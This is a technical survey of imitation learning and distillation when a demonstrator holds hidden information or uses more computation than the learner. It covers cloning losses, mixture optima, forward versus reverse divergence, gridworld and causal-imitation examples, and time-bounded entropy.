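# Imitating demonstrators who used more computation than the learner has

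## Background: imitation, distillation and unequal computation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying recorded examples of a person or another system acting. Engineers like it because people can often demonstrate a skill they could not write as a program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest successes. ALVINN trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to steer a vehicle from camera images, and the system went on to drive across North America. Large language models learn in much the same way, by imitating written text.

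The demonstrator produces the examples, and the learner is the model that copies them. The learner receives a record of outputs, such as steering angles, chess moves or sentences, usually without the computation that produced them. If a chess program examined millions of positions before choosing a move, the training data may contain only the move, and the learner may have to produce its own move in a fraction of a second with no search. It is not obvious what such a learner learns, and the answer affects how far people should trust models trained this way.

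### Policies, cloning and distillation

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from a demonstrator. It treats the record as a set of question-and-answer pairs and trains the policy to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. *LM-GRASP* (2026), where the demonstrator is a search program that puts jobs in order, gives the loss in one line:

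$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of situations $s$ and actions $a$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The penalty for a single example is about 0.1 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 90%, about 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Minimizing the total penalty means finding the weights that make the demonstrator's record most probable. The formula doesn't measure whether an action was good or how much effort went into choosing it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, is a special case of behavior cloning.

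When the demonstrator is itself a model or a procedure, the usual name is distillation, and the two parties become teacher and student. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the term to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 on image classifiers. Distillation comes in two forms, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) sets out both. If the teacher reveals its probabilities, the student can match the whole distribution at each point in the text:

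$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\; D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the teacher reveals only finished text, the student trains on that text with the cloning loss above. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 60% and "so" 40%. Probabilities convey that split at once, whereas a sample shows one word, and the student has to see many similar cases before the ratio emerges. With unlimited data and the usual choice of $D$ the two forms lead to the same place, so the difference is mostly one of efficiency.

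In practice, the student often has only the teacher's samples to learn from. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them and a shared tokenizer, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) reports that the strongest teachers for web agents usually offer neither. A student trained on samples copies the teacher's phrasing and tone along with its decisions.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Developers routinely train smaller models on traces from frontier systems, but a dataset can also contain the answers without the traces. Removing the traces changes the learner's task because of how a language model uses computation.

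### Fixed effort per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces the probabilities for the next token. The stack has the same number of layers whether that token is "the" or the answer to an olympiad problem. A model that must answer in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute". *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes this phrase from earlier work on scratchpads, a forerunner of today's reasoning traces.

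The amount of arithmetic per token does grow with the length of the context, but nearly all the extra work happens in parallel, so the number of steps that can build on one another hardly grows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper limits on that number for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting each elementary operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, as a step. The limit is 4,490 steps per token for the smallest model analysed and 11,662 for the largest. In the largest model, only 340 of those steps depend on the length of the text, even at the maximum length.

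A model can get around the limit by writing. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can start from a result that the earlier pass needed all its layers to reach. Writing a thousand tokens therefore allows a thousand passes in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a toy problem in which a model is given a list of symmetry operations, such as ways to shuffle five objects, and must find the single operation equivalent to applying them all in order. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result after each step solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the experimenters erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without the steps solved short lists but failed when the lists were too long for their layers to track.

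Theoretical results also show that transformers can solve more problems when they can write more steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that written steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically with the input length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the input length, slightly generalized transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) finds no point at which extra steps stop helping. For any reasonable limit of $r(n) \ge n$ steps on inputs of length $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some problems are solvable with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but not with $r(n)$. These results describe what happens as inputs grow, so they do not give the input size at which a particular model fails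 on a particular problem. They also assume that only text is passed from one token to the next. Designs that feed internal states back into the network could carry out long chains of steps without writing them down.

### Where the extra computation comes from

Search provides the clearest example of unequal computation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, with 50 milliseconds per move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the engine searched for about 1.5 seconds per board and roughly 8,864 days for the whole dataset. In the cloning version, the learner, a transformer of at most 16 layers, was trained to predict the engine's best move from the board in one forward pass. It became a strong player, though weaker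 than the engine.

Deliberation produces the same mismatch in language models. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a competition problem and then give an answer a few characters long. A second model trained on only the problem and the answer has to learn to do in one step what took the first model thousands. He and colleagues measured how much correct answers depend on this reasoning by erasing the traces of open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, before the models answered. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, the share of correct answers fell by 0.52 to 0.82. This drop is probably larger than the true gap between reasoning first and answering in a single pass, because the models had not been trained to answer such problems directly. The best score they could reach in a single pass is unknown.

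Tools widen the difference further. If a question asks what a short program prints after ten thousand rounds of a loop, a demonstrator with a code interpreter can run the program and report the number. The learner receives only the question and the number. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, state formally that if a small model cannot represent the procedure a tool carries out, training on answers alone leaves an error that no amount of data removes. They assume that such procedures exist and do not prove it for any given model, but a loop in which every round depends on the one before is a good candidate.

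Hindsight is less obvious, because the demonstrator may be no faster or better equipped than the learner, and simply knew how things would turn out. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, based a training method partly on this. When their model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed, as though it had needed no help. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off failed attempts by a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and let the same model continue from the cut. It reached the right answer 77% of the time with a worked solution in view, and 37% without. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 50%. Textbook solutions are also written with hindsight, since the author knew where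 the argument was going and left out the dead ends.

### Missing computation and missing information

A learner may fail to match a demonstrator because of a computation gap or an information gap. In a computation gap, the learner could match the demonstrator if it had unlimited time to think about the same input. For example, the best chess move follows from the board, and a program's output follows from its code. In an information gap, even unlimited time would not be enough. A card player who has glimpsed an opponent's hand acts on something the learner cannot work out, so a learner that copies this player can at best average over the hands the opponent might have held. Tools can create either gap, since a calculator supplies computation while a private database supplies facts. Hindsight is a borderline case. The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so an unlimited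 reasoner would gain nothing from seeing it, but to a learner that cannot find the solution it acts like a hidden fact. Most of the theory concerns the information gap, under the name "imitation gap". The computation gap is a form of misspecification, which means that no policy the learner can represent matches the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and colleagues give the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one example of misspecification.

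### The gap in ordinary text

These gaps also exist in human writing, not just in the output of chess engines and reasoning models. A proof that takes a minute to read may have taken its author a year to find. A table in a chemistry paper can represent months of laboratory work, and it involves gaps in both computation and information, because some of its numbers were calculated and others came from instrument readings that nobody could have deduced. A language model that learns to predict such documents applies the same stack of layers to each token as it does for a shopping list.

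Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was answering the argument that a model trained to imitate human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. For example, a line of text might give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest, and no published method does that in reasonable time for primes hundreds of digits long. The difficulty arises because the page reverses the order of the writer's work. If the product came last, the model would only have to multiply. Yudkowsky made a similar point about text that people polish for hours or days but a model must predict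 as it reads.

That much is hard to dispute, and few of the commenters on the post did, but they objected to what it seemed to imply about real models. One replied that a loss function reveals very little about what a system with limited resources will learn, since some people try to predict lottery numbers and the reward for success does not make them able to. Another saw no reason to think that current architectures, at any realistic size, could ever predict that well. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the supposed ceiling at human ability. Both sides can be right. The network will keep failing to factor the number, however much the loss penalizes it, so training has to settle on some other behavior, which is what matters for a learner with fixed computation.

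If missing work is part of what makes text hard to learn from, then restoring it should help. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested this idea. They treat a document $X$ as the compressed result of an unseen thought process $Z$, so that

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

Ordinary training fits $p(X)$ alone and leaves the thoughts implicit. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini guess the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage of a mathematical corpus, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and guessed thoughts together. This model scored 25.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A model trained many times on the same raw text scored 5.7%, and one trained on far more raw text without repeats scored 11.2%.

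Some of that gain surely comes from the knowledge that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, put into the guessed thoughts. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the same corpus, with reasoning steps written in, is a fairer comparison, and it reached 19.4%. Keeping the thoughts separate from the text they explain still added six points. In a further experiment, the small model first trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then generated its own and improved over at least three rounds of training on them. Written-out thoughts therefore make the text more useful for training, although the experiment does not show what the model trained on raw text learned instead.

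Imitating a demonstrator who used more computation might cause three problems that are worth testing for. A learner that cannot work out the demonstrator's answer might learn to state a guess with the demonstrator's confidence. It might come to rely on spurious heuristics, which are shortcuts that happen to fit the training answers but have nothing to do with why those answers are right. The gap in computation might also cause goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a different aim from the intended one.

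## What imitation learns when the demonstrator has hidden information

Hidden information is easier to analyze than missing computation, because a short calculation gives the exact policy that training approaches. Suppose a path forks and there is a reward at the end of one branch. The demonstrator knows which branch has the reward and always takes it. The learner sees the fork but not the reward, so its training examples differ only in the direction taken. The learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's policy, but some policy available to it still has the lowest loss.

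### The mixture optimum

Let $Z$ stand for what the learner sees, $R$ for the hidden context (here, the branch with the reward) and $A$ for the action. The demonstrator's policy is $q(A \mid Z, R)$. The learner's policy is $p(A \mid Z)$, which cannot depend on $R$. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

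The KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the learner's is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Researchers call it the forward divergence when the demonstrator's distribution comes first. Behavior cloning minimizes the forward divergence, because the cloning loss differs from it only by the entropy of the demonstrator's distribution, which the learner cannot change.

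Hossain and colleagues worked out the minimum for a teacher that has read a worked solution and a student that has not, but their argument holds for any hidden context. Fix one view $z$ and average the divergence over all the contexts that could lie behind it. Write $\bar q(a) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}[q(a \mid z, R)]$ for the demonstrator's average behavior. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\Big[\sum_a q(a \mid z, R) \log q(a \mid z, R)\Big] - \sum_a \bar q(a) \log p(a \mid z)$$

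The hidden context has dropped out of the part that contains $p$. Since $\log p(a \mid z)$ is the same number whatever $R$ is, only the average of $q$ matters there. Adding and subtracting $\sum_a \bar q(a) \log \bar q(a)$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

The learner controls only the last term, which is zero exactly when $p = \bar q$. The best policy is therefore

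$$p^*(A \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(A \mid Z, R) \mid Z\big]$$

This is the mixture optimum, the average of the demonstrator's behavior over everything the learner cannot tell apart. The other term is a loss that no amount of training removes. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(A; R \mid Z = z)$, which measures how much the demonstrator's action would reveal about the hidden context to someone who already knows $z$. In terms of entropy $H$, the standard measure of a distribution's uncertainty,

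$$I(A; R \mid Z = z) = H(p^*) - \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[H(q(\cdot \mid z, R))\big]$$

Mutual information is never negative, so the learner ends up at least as uncertain as the demonstrator is on average.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved that training leads to this average for agents moving through simulated worlds, and introduced the term "imitation gap". Their proof assumes that the learner can represent every policy based on its own view. The average also depends on the training data. If the reward is on the left in 90% of the examples, the learner gives left a 90% probability, even if that proportion later changes in the world.

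### The fork in numbers

Suppose the reward is equally likely to be on either side. The demonstrator always goes the correct way, so its entropy is zero. The learner's best policy gives each branch 50%, and its loss cannot fall below $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the reward is on the left 90% of the time, the best policy is 90/10 and the floor is

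$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

A more confident learner would do worse. If it put 99% on the left, its average log loss would be 2.31 nats in the even case and 0.47 in the 90/10 case. So when hidden information is the demonstrator's only advantage, log loss favors a calibrated learner, whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time.

The learner's behavior depends on how it chooses actions from these probabilities. If it samples, it goes left nine times in ten wherever the reward is, and it is correct with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. If it is greedy and takes the most probable action, it always goes left and is correct 90% of the time. Its behavior then looks exactly like that of an agent that knows the reward is on the left. If left and right are equally likely, both rules succeed half the time, and a tiny accident of training decides which branch the greedy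 learner always takes.

Robots often have continuous actions, such as steering angles, and engineers commonly train them on squared error instead of log loss. The best prediction is then the average action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this average as the imitator's target. The average can be much worse than a mixture of the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator swerves left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, for reasons the learner cannot see, the average action is to drive straight into it.

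Language models show some sign of the predicted increase in uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a copy of itself that could see the worked solution. The student's most probable token matched the teacher's 93.2% of the time at first and 88.8% by the end. The student's entropy reached 0.70, compared with 0.49 when they trained only on attempts with correct answers, where the solution gave the teacher little advantage. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the training code also capped how much any one token could add to the loss, and Hossain and colleagues show that such a cap can itself push a student away from its teacher.

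### Forward and reverse divergence

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward divergence is large when the learner gives little probability to something the demonstrator does. Reverse divergence averages over the learner's actions instead, so it is large when the learner does something the demonstrator rarely does. *KDFP* (2026), an account of distillation in language models, says forward training produces "mean-seeking" students, whose answers are varied but sometimes nonsensical, while reverse training produces "mode-seeking" students (a mode is a peak of a distribution), whose answers are less varied but often more accurate.

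Suppose the demonstrator's average behavior at the obstacle is 49.5% left, 1% straight and 49.5% right. Suppose also that the learner can only spread its probability evenly or commit to one side.

| Learner's policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each action | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% left, 1% straight, 1% right | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward training produces the even spread, so the learner drives into the obstacle a third of the time, while reverse training settles on one side and the learner almost always gets past. The results differ only because the learner cannot represent 49.5/1/49.5. If it could, both divergences would be zero at that policy, and reverse training would not favor a side.

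Hidden information adds a complication, because the learner then faces a different target in each context. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives the answer for a student with several teachers, and the same algebra covers one teacher with several hidden contexts. Averaging reverse divergences leads to a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_{\text{rev}}(a \mid z) \propto \prod_r q(a \mid z, r)^{P(r \mid z)}$$

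Suppose the demonstrator takes the correct branch at the fork 99% of the time, since zero probabilities would make the reverse divergence infinite. With even odds, the geometric mean is still 50/50, so reverse training favors neither branch. With 90/10 odds in favor of the left branch, reverse training gives that branch a probability of 97.5%, whereas forward training gives it 89.2%. Reverse training therefore exaggerates any lean in the evidence, and the learner is no longer calibrated.

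The geometric mean also favors actions that are acceptable in every context. Add a third option at the fork, waiting, and suppose the demonstrator chooses the correct branch 79% of the time, waits 20% of the time and takes the wrong branch 1% of the time. If each branch is equally likely to be correct, forward training makes the learner wait 20% of the time, and reverse training makes it wait 53% of the time. *DemoPSD* (2026) uses this property. It combines a student with a teacher that has privileged information by multiplying their probabilities, so a token scores well only if both give it a high probability. Adding the probabilities instead could merge two sharp peaks into one diffuse target.

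No choice of divergence removes the underlying problem. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, consider a broad family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. They construct a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which the copied policy falls short of the best policy available to the learner by at least

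$$\frac{(1 - \epsilon)(1 - \gamma)}{4}$$

even with infinite data. Here $\gamma$ measures how much the observations reveal about the true state, with 1 meaning everything, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes. The comparison is with the learner's own best policy, not the demonstrator's, so hidden information costs the learner more than the unavoidable price of seeing less.

### Why a fully informed teacher never looks

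The largest losses come in tasks where the learner could find out what it needs to know. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld called 1D-Lighthouse, a corridor with positions numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent can see only $i$ squares in each direction, but it remembers what it has seen and done. The teacher sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal.

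An agent with limited sight should pick a direction and walk until the end comes into view, then turn around and walk to the other end if the goal is not there. But while neither end is in view, a fully informed teacher's instruction is "left" in half the cases that look the same to the student and "right" in the other half. A student trained to imitate this teacher therefore learns to step left or right with equal probability at every square. It wanders at random until it happens to see an end, and then heads directly for the goal.

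With $N = 10$ and a view of one square, the teacher needs 10 steps, and an agent that searches sensibly needs 19 on average. The student walks randomly, so it takes $9^2 = 81$ steps on average to bring an end into view and then another 10, for a total of 91. The teacher never needs to walk to an empty end and turn back, so the student has no example of a search to copy.

Weihs and colleagues tested the idea in a two-dimensional version, with the goal in a random corner of a square grid. They paired students with teachers that acted optimally for a given range of sight, and trained 25 students per pairing. Students did nearly as well as their own range allowed when the teacher saw no farther than they did, because such a teacher also has to search. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the widest gaps did not always give the worst results. When student and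 teacher had the same range, cloning came within 5% of the optimum within the training budget in every run if both could see one square, but in only 52% of runs if both could see five.

Sometimes the learner must take a separate action to see what the teacher already knows. In another of their tasks, the agent must cross a grid of lava in the dark, and it can turn on the light with a switch. The teacher follows the shortest path whether or not the light is on, so it never uses the switch. Its demonstrations therefore pair black images with correct moves. Pure imitation got a reward of 0.88 out of 1 in a lit version of the task and 0 in the dark version, even though the dark grid was smaller. When harmless walls replaced the lava, the reward was 0.96 in the light and 0.11 in the dark.

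Imitation also fails to teach safe fallback options that the teacher never uses. Weihs and colleagues describe a room with four doors. One door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed ten-symbol code. Of the three unlocked doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that averages over the three unlocked doors has an expected reward of −2/3 per episode, and the imitation methods tested scored −0.59. The student's best choice is the coded door, but averaging the teacher's choices gives that door zero probability because the teacher never opens it. Reinforcement learning, which learns from reward by trial and error, did not find the code and scored 0. ADVISOR, their method of imitating only where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice, scored 1.

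### When past actions become false evidence

The random walk in the corridor depends on which paths the student trains on. Weihs and colleagues assumed that it trains on all possible paths, including ones the teacher would never take. Ordinary behavior cloning uses only the teacher's own paths. In those, a first step to the left always means that the goal is on the left, and the teacher keeps going left. A student that remembers its moves learns this pattern. It chooses its first step at random, then treats that step as evidence of where the goal is, as though the teacher had taken it, and continues to the end with nearly full confidence. Half the time it arrives at an empty end, which never happens in the demonstrations.

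Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this behavior "latching" in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They study tasks in which the history gradually reveals the hidden context, so a good learner could eventually act as the expert does. In their continuous control tasks, learners trained only on the expert's recordings did worse with access to the history than without it. On-policy learners, which train on situations their own actions lead to, used the history to identify the context and recovered from early mistakes.

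On-policy training can also make exploration worse. In DAgger, the best-known on-policy method, the learner acts and the expert labels every step with the correct action. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) considers tasks in which the agent must walk a long way toward a possible goal before it can tell whether the goal is there. The expert's labels on the same path then point toward different goals in different episodes, and DAgger explores worse than plain cloning. In the corridor, a student that latches onto one direction sees an end after 9 steps, while one that averages over the directions at every step needs 81. False confidence is useful here because it keeps the student walking in one direction. The two findings are compatible, since on-policy training helps when the context becomes clear as the episode goes on and hurts when only a determined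 search would reveal it.

### When the gap does little harm

In many practical problems the learner can infer most of what it cannot see. A single camera image of a walking robot does not show how fast its legs are moving, but a few consecutive images nearly do. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in a setting where engineers train a teacher on the exact state of a simulator and then distill it into a student that sees only images.

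They start from the student's belief $b_h$, the probability of each possible true state given everything observed up to step $h$. The decodability error is the average probability that the best guess about the state is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_h = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\big]$$

The mixture optimum is equivalent to drawing a state from this belief and doing what the teacher would do there. Song and colleagues prove that if total reward lies between 0 and 1, such a student loses at most twice the sum of the errors over all $H$ time steps:

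$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h$$

The factor of two comes from comparing the drawn state with the true state. If the best guess has probability $m$, the two states match with probability at least $m^2$, so they differ with probability at most $1 - m^2$, which is no more than $2(1 - m)$. Over 100 steps, an error of 0.1% per step gives a bound of 0.2, but an error of 1% gives a bound of 2, which guarantees nothing. The bound also guarantees nothing for the lighthouse, where the error is 50% until an end comes into view.

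Whether the errors accumulate depends on how predictable the world is. Song and colleagues analyze a model in which each observation reveals the state except with a small probability $\delta$. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, each new observation adds to what the student already knows, and the errors shrink so quickly that their sum stays proportional to $\delta$ however long the task lasts. If each new state is random and independent of the last, a longer memory does not help, and the gap between teacher and student can grow in proportion to $\delta H$ over $H$ steps. Cai and colleagues identify a related condition under which distillation works with a manageable amount of data and computation: the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state.

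Song and colleagues then trained simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids. Without added randomness, students trained with DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning from images on all three and learned faster. Behavior cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. They then added random noise to every motor command for the dog and the humanoid. Reinforcement learning's lead over DAgger generally grew with the noise, and showing the student more past images did not help DAgger. This fits the theory, although the noise was artificial and the proofs cover much simpler environments.

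Song and colleagues trained teachers under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each into a student that had to cope with noise of 0.2. Surprisingly, the teacher trained at 0.2 was not the best one to copy. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog.

This is because a student does not need to know the state if the teacher would act the same way in every state the student considers possible. Song and colleagues therefore define an action-prediction error, which uses the probability of the best guess about the teacher's action instead of the best guess about the state. Their bound still holds with this smaller error. A teacher with unreliable motors cannot use a plan that depends on its exact position, so it learns to act similarly in similar states. The more successful noise-trained teachers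 had lower action-prediction error, and the advantage disappeared when the student's world was free of noise. The formula for the leftover loss leads to the same conclusion, since $I(A; R \mid Z)$ measures only the hidden information that is reflected in the teacher's actions.

### When matching the demonstrator is possible

Even a visible difference in actions does no harm if it does not affect the outcome. Research on causal inference therefore examines whether the learner can earn the same reward as the demonstrator, even if it acts differently. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a learner that studies human drivers in drone video. The drones record positions and speeds but miss the tail lights of the car in front, which the drivers react to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the drivers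 always earn the full reward of 1. A learner that exactly matches how often the drivers take each action, given what the drone records, earns 0.5 on average, the same as if it acted at random.

Zhang and colleagues call a demonstrator's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that achieves it in every world consistent with a given causal diagram, a drawing of which quantities influence which. They prove that, for a single decision, performance is imitable exactly when the learner can see a set of variables that accounts for every link between the demonstrator's action and the reward, apart from the effect of the action itself. Cloning based on those variables is then enough. The tail light example fails this test because the light influences both the driver's action and which actions are good. If it influenced only the driver's action, the learner could ignore it without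 doing any worse. The test covers all worlds that fit the diagram, so a learner that fails it might still succeed in a particular one.

Shao and colleagues add a case in which cloning misses even the average of the demonstrator's intentions. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasons and local events that the records omit. The recorded prices also move with operating costs, which fluctuate and which the experts don't know when they set their margins. If those fluctuations are correlated with the history the learner sees, the learner copies their effect on prices as though the experts had intended it. They remove this bias by using older parts of the history, assuming that fluctuations from long enough ago are unrelated to current ones.

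In a sequence of decisions, the timing of information also matters. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the exact test to sequences and find that a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the learner could not imitate. They also describe a learner without a microphone that imitates a driver who responds to car horns. In their simplified world, the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. Without side cameras, no policy scores more than 0.5. With them, the learner can match the driver exactly, but it has to infer from the positions of the three cars whether a horn sounded, while the driver could hear it.

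## What changes when the demonstrator has more computation instead

Suppose the demonstrator and the learner see the same input $X$, such as a chessboard or a sum, and the demonstrator's answer $A$ follows from $X$ by a fixed procedure. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid X)$ is then zero. There is no hidden context to average over, so the mixture optimum is the demonstrator's own policy, but a learner with less computation may be unable to reach it. For example, a network that gets one pass over a program's code usually cannot predict what the program will print after ten thousand loops.

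The prediction fails because the mixture formula assumes a learner that can represent any function of its input. Shannon's information theory also ignores limits on computation, since entropy counts only the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly this fits machine learning. In Shannon's theory, applying a deterministic function never increases entropy. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, obeys nearly the same rule. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, and its weights hold megabytes of information about how to play. Yet by either measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm fit in a short program.

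### Randomness from a formula

Cryptography supplies the cleanest case of an answer that is fully determined and still unpredictable. A pseudorandom generator is a function $G$ that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits, which no efficient test $D$ can tell from coin flips:

$$\Big|\Pr_{s}\big[D(G(s)) = 1\big] - \Pr_{u}\big[D(u) = 1\big]\Big| < \mathrm{negl}(k)$$

Here $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ true coin flips, and $\mathrm{negl}(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial. An equivalent definition is that no efficient method can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time.

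Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and two observers who know the generator must predict each bit from the bits before it. One has unlimited time and can try all $2^{256}$ seeds, keeping those that fit the bits so far. Its total surprise over the whole sequence is at most 256 bits, because the seed has no more entropy than that. The other must work efficiently, and its surprise is close to one bit for every bit it sees, or about a million bits in total, even though it has the same information as the first.

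Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. In late November, after a run of AI-generated proofs, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now expects the conjecture to be settled soon. He also expects some newly found algorithms to break cryptosystems in current use, so any particular generator might turn out to be predictable.

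### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues build the observer's time limit into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can draw samples from a distribution, and compute the probability of any string, within $T$ steps. Among these, pick the program that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, counting both the length $|P|$ of the program and the bits needed to encode the data with its help:

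$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The two parts of that minimum get separate names:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^*(X)\big]$$

$H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the surprise that remains under the best model that runs within the time limit. $S_T$ is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that model has to contain. True coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since "every bit is 50/50" is a short program. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is low in both. Imitation calls for the conditional version, in which the program is given the situations and has to predict only the demonstrator's outputs.

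With polynomial time allowed, the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of nearly $n$ bits and epiplexity close to a constant. The learner can predict it no better than coin flips and has nothing to learn from it. Some slow procedures are more useful to learn from. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of on/off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbors'. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from a random starting row of 64 cells, which fully determines the answer. The three rules they tested differ only in a table of eight entries and take the same amount of work to run.

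| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | High | Low | Made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | Kept falling with more compute |

The amount of computation behind a demonstrator's answer doesn't determine how much a bounded learner can learn from it. For example, such a learner can learn something from a demonstrator that runs the cellular automaton rule 54, but the output of one that runs rule 30 is no more useful to it than random bits.

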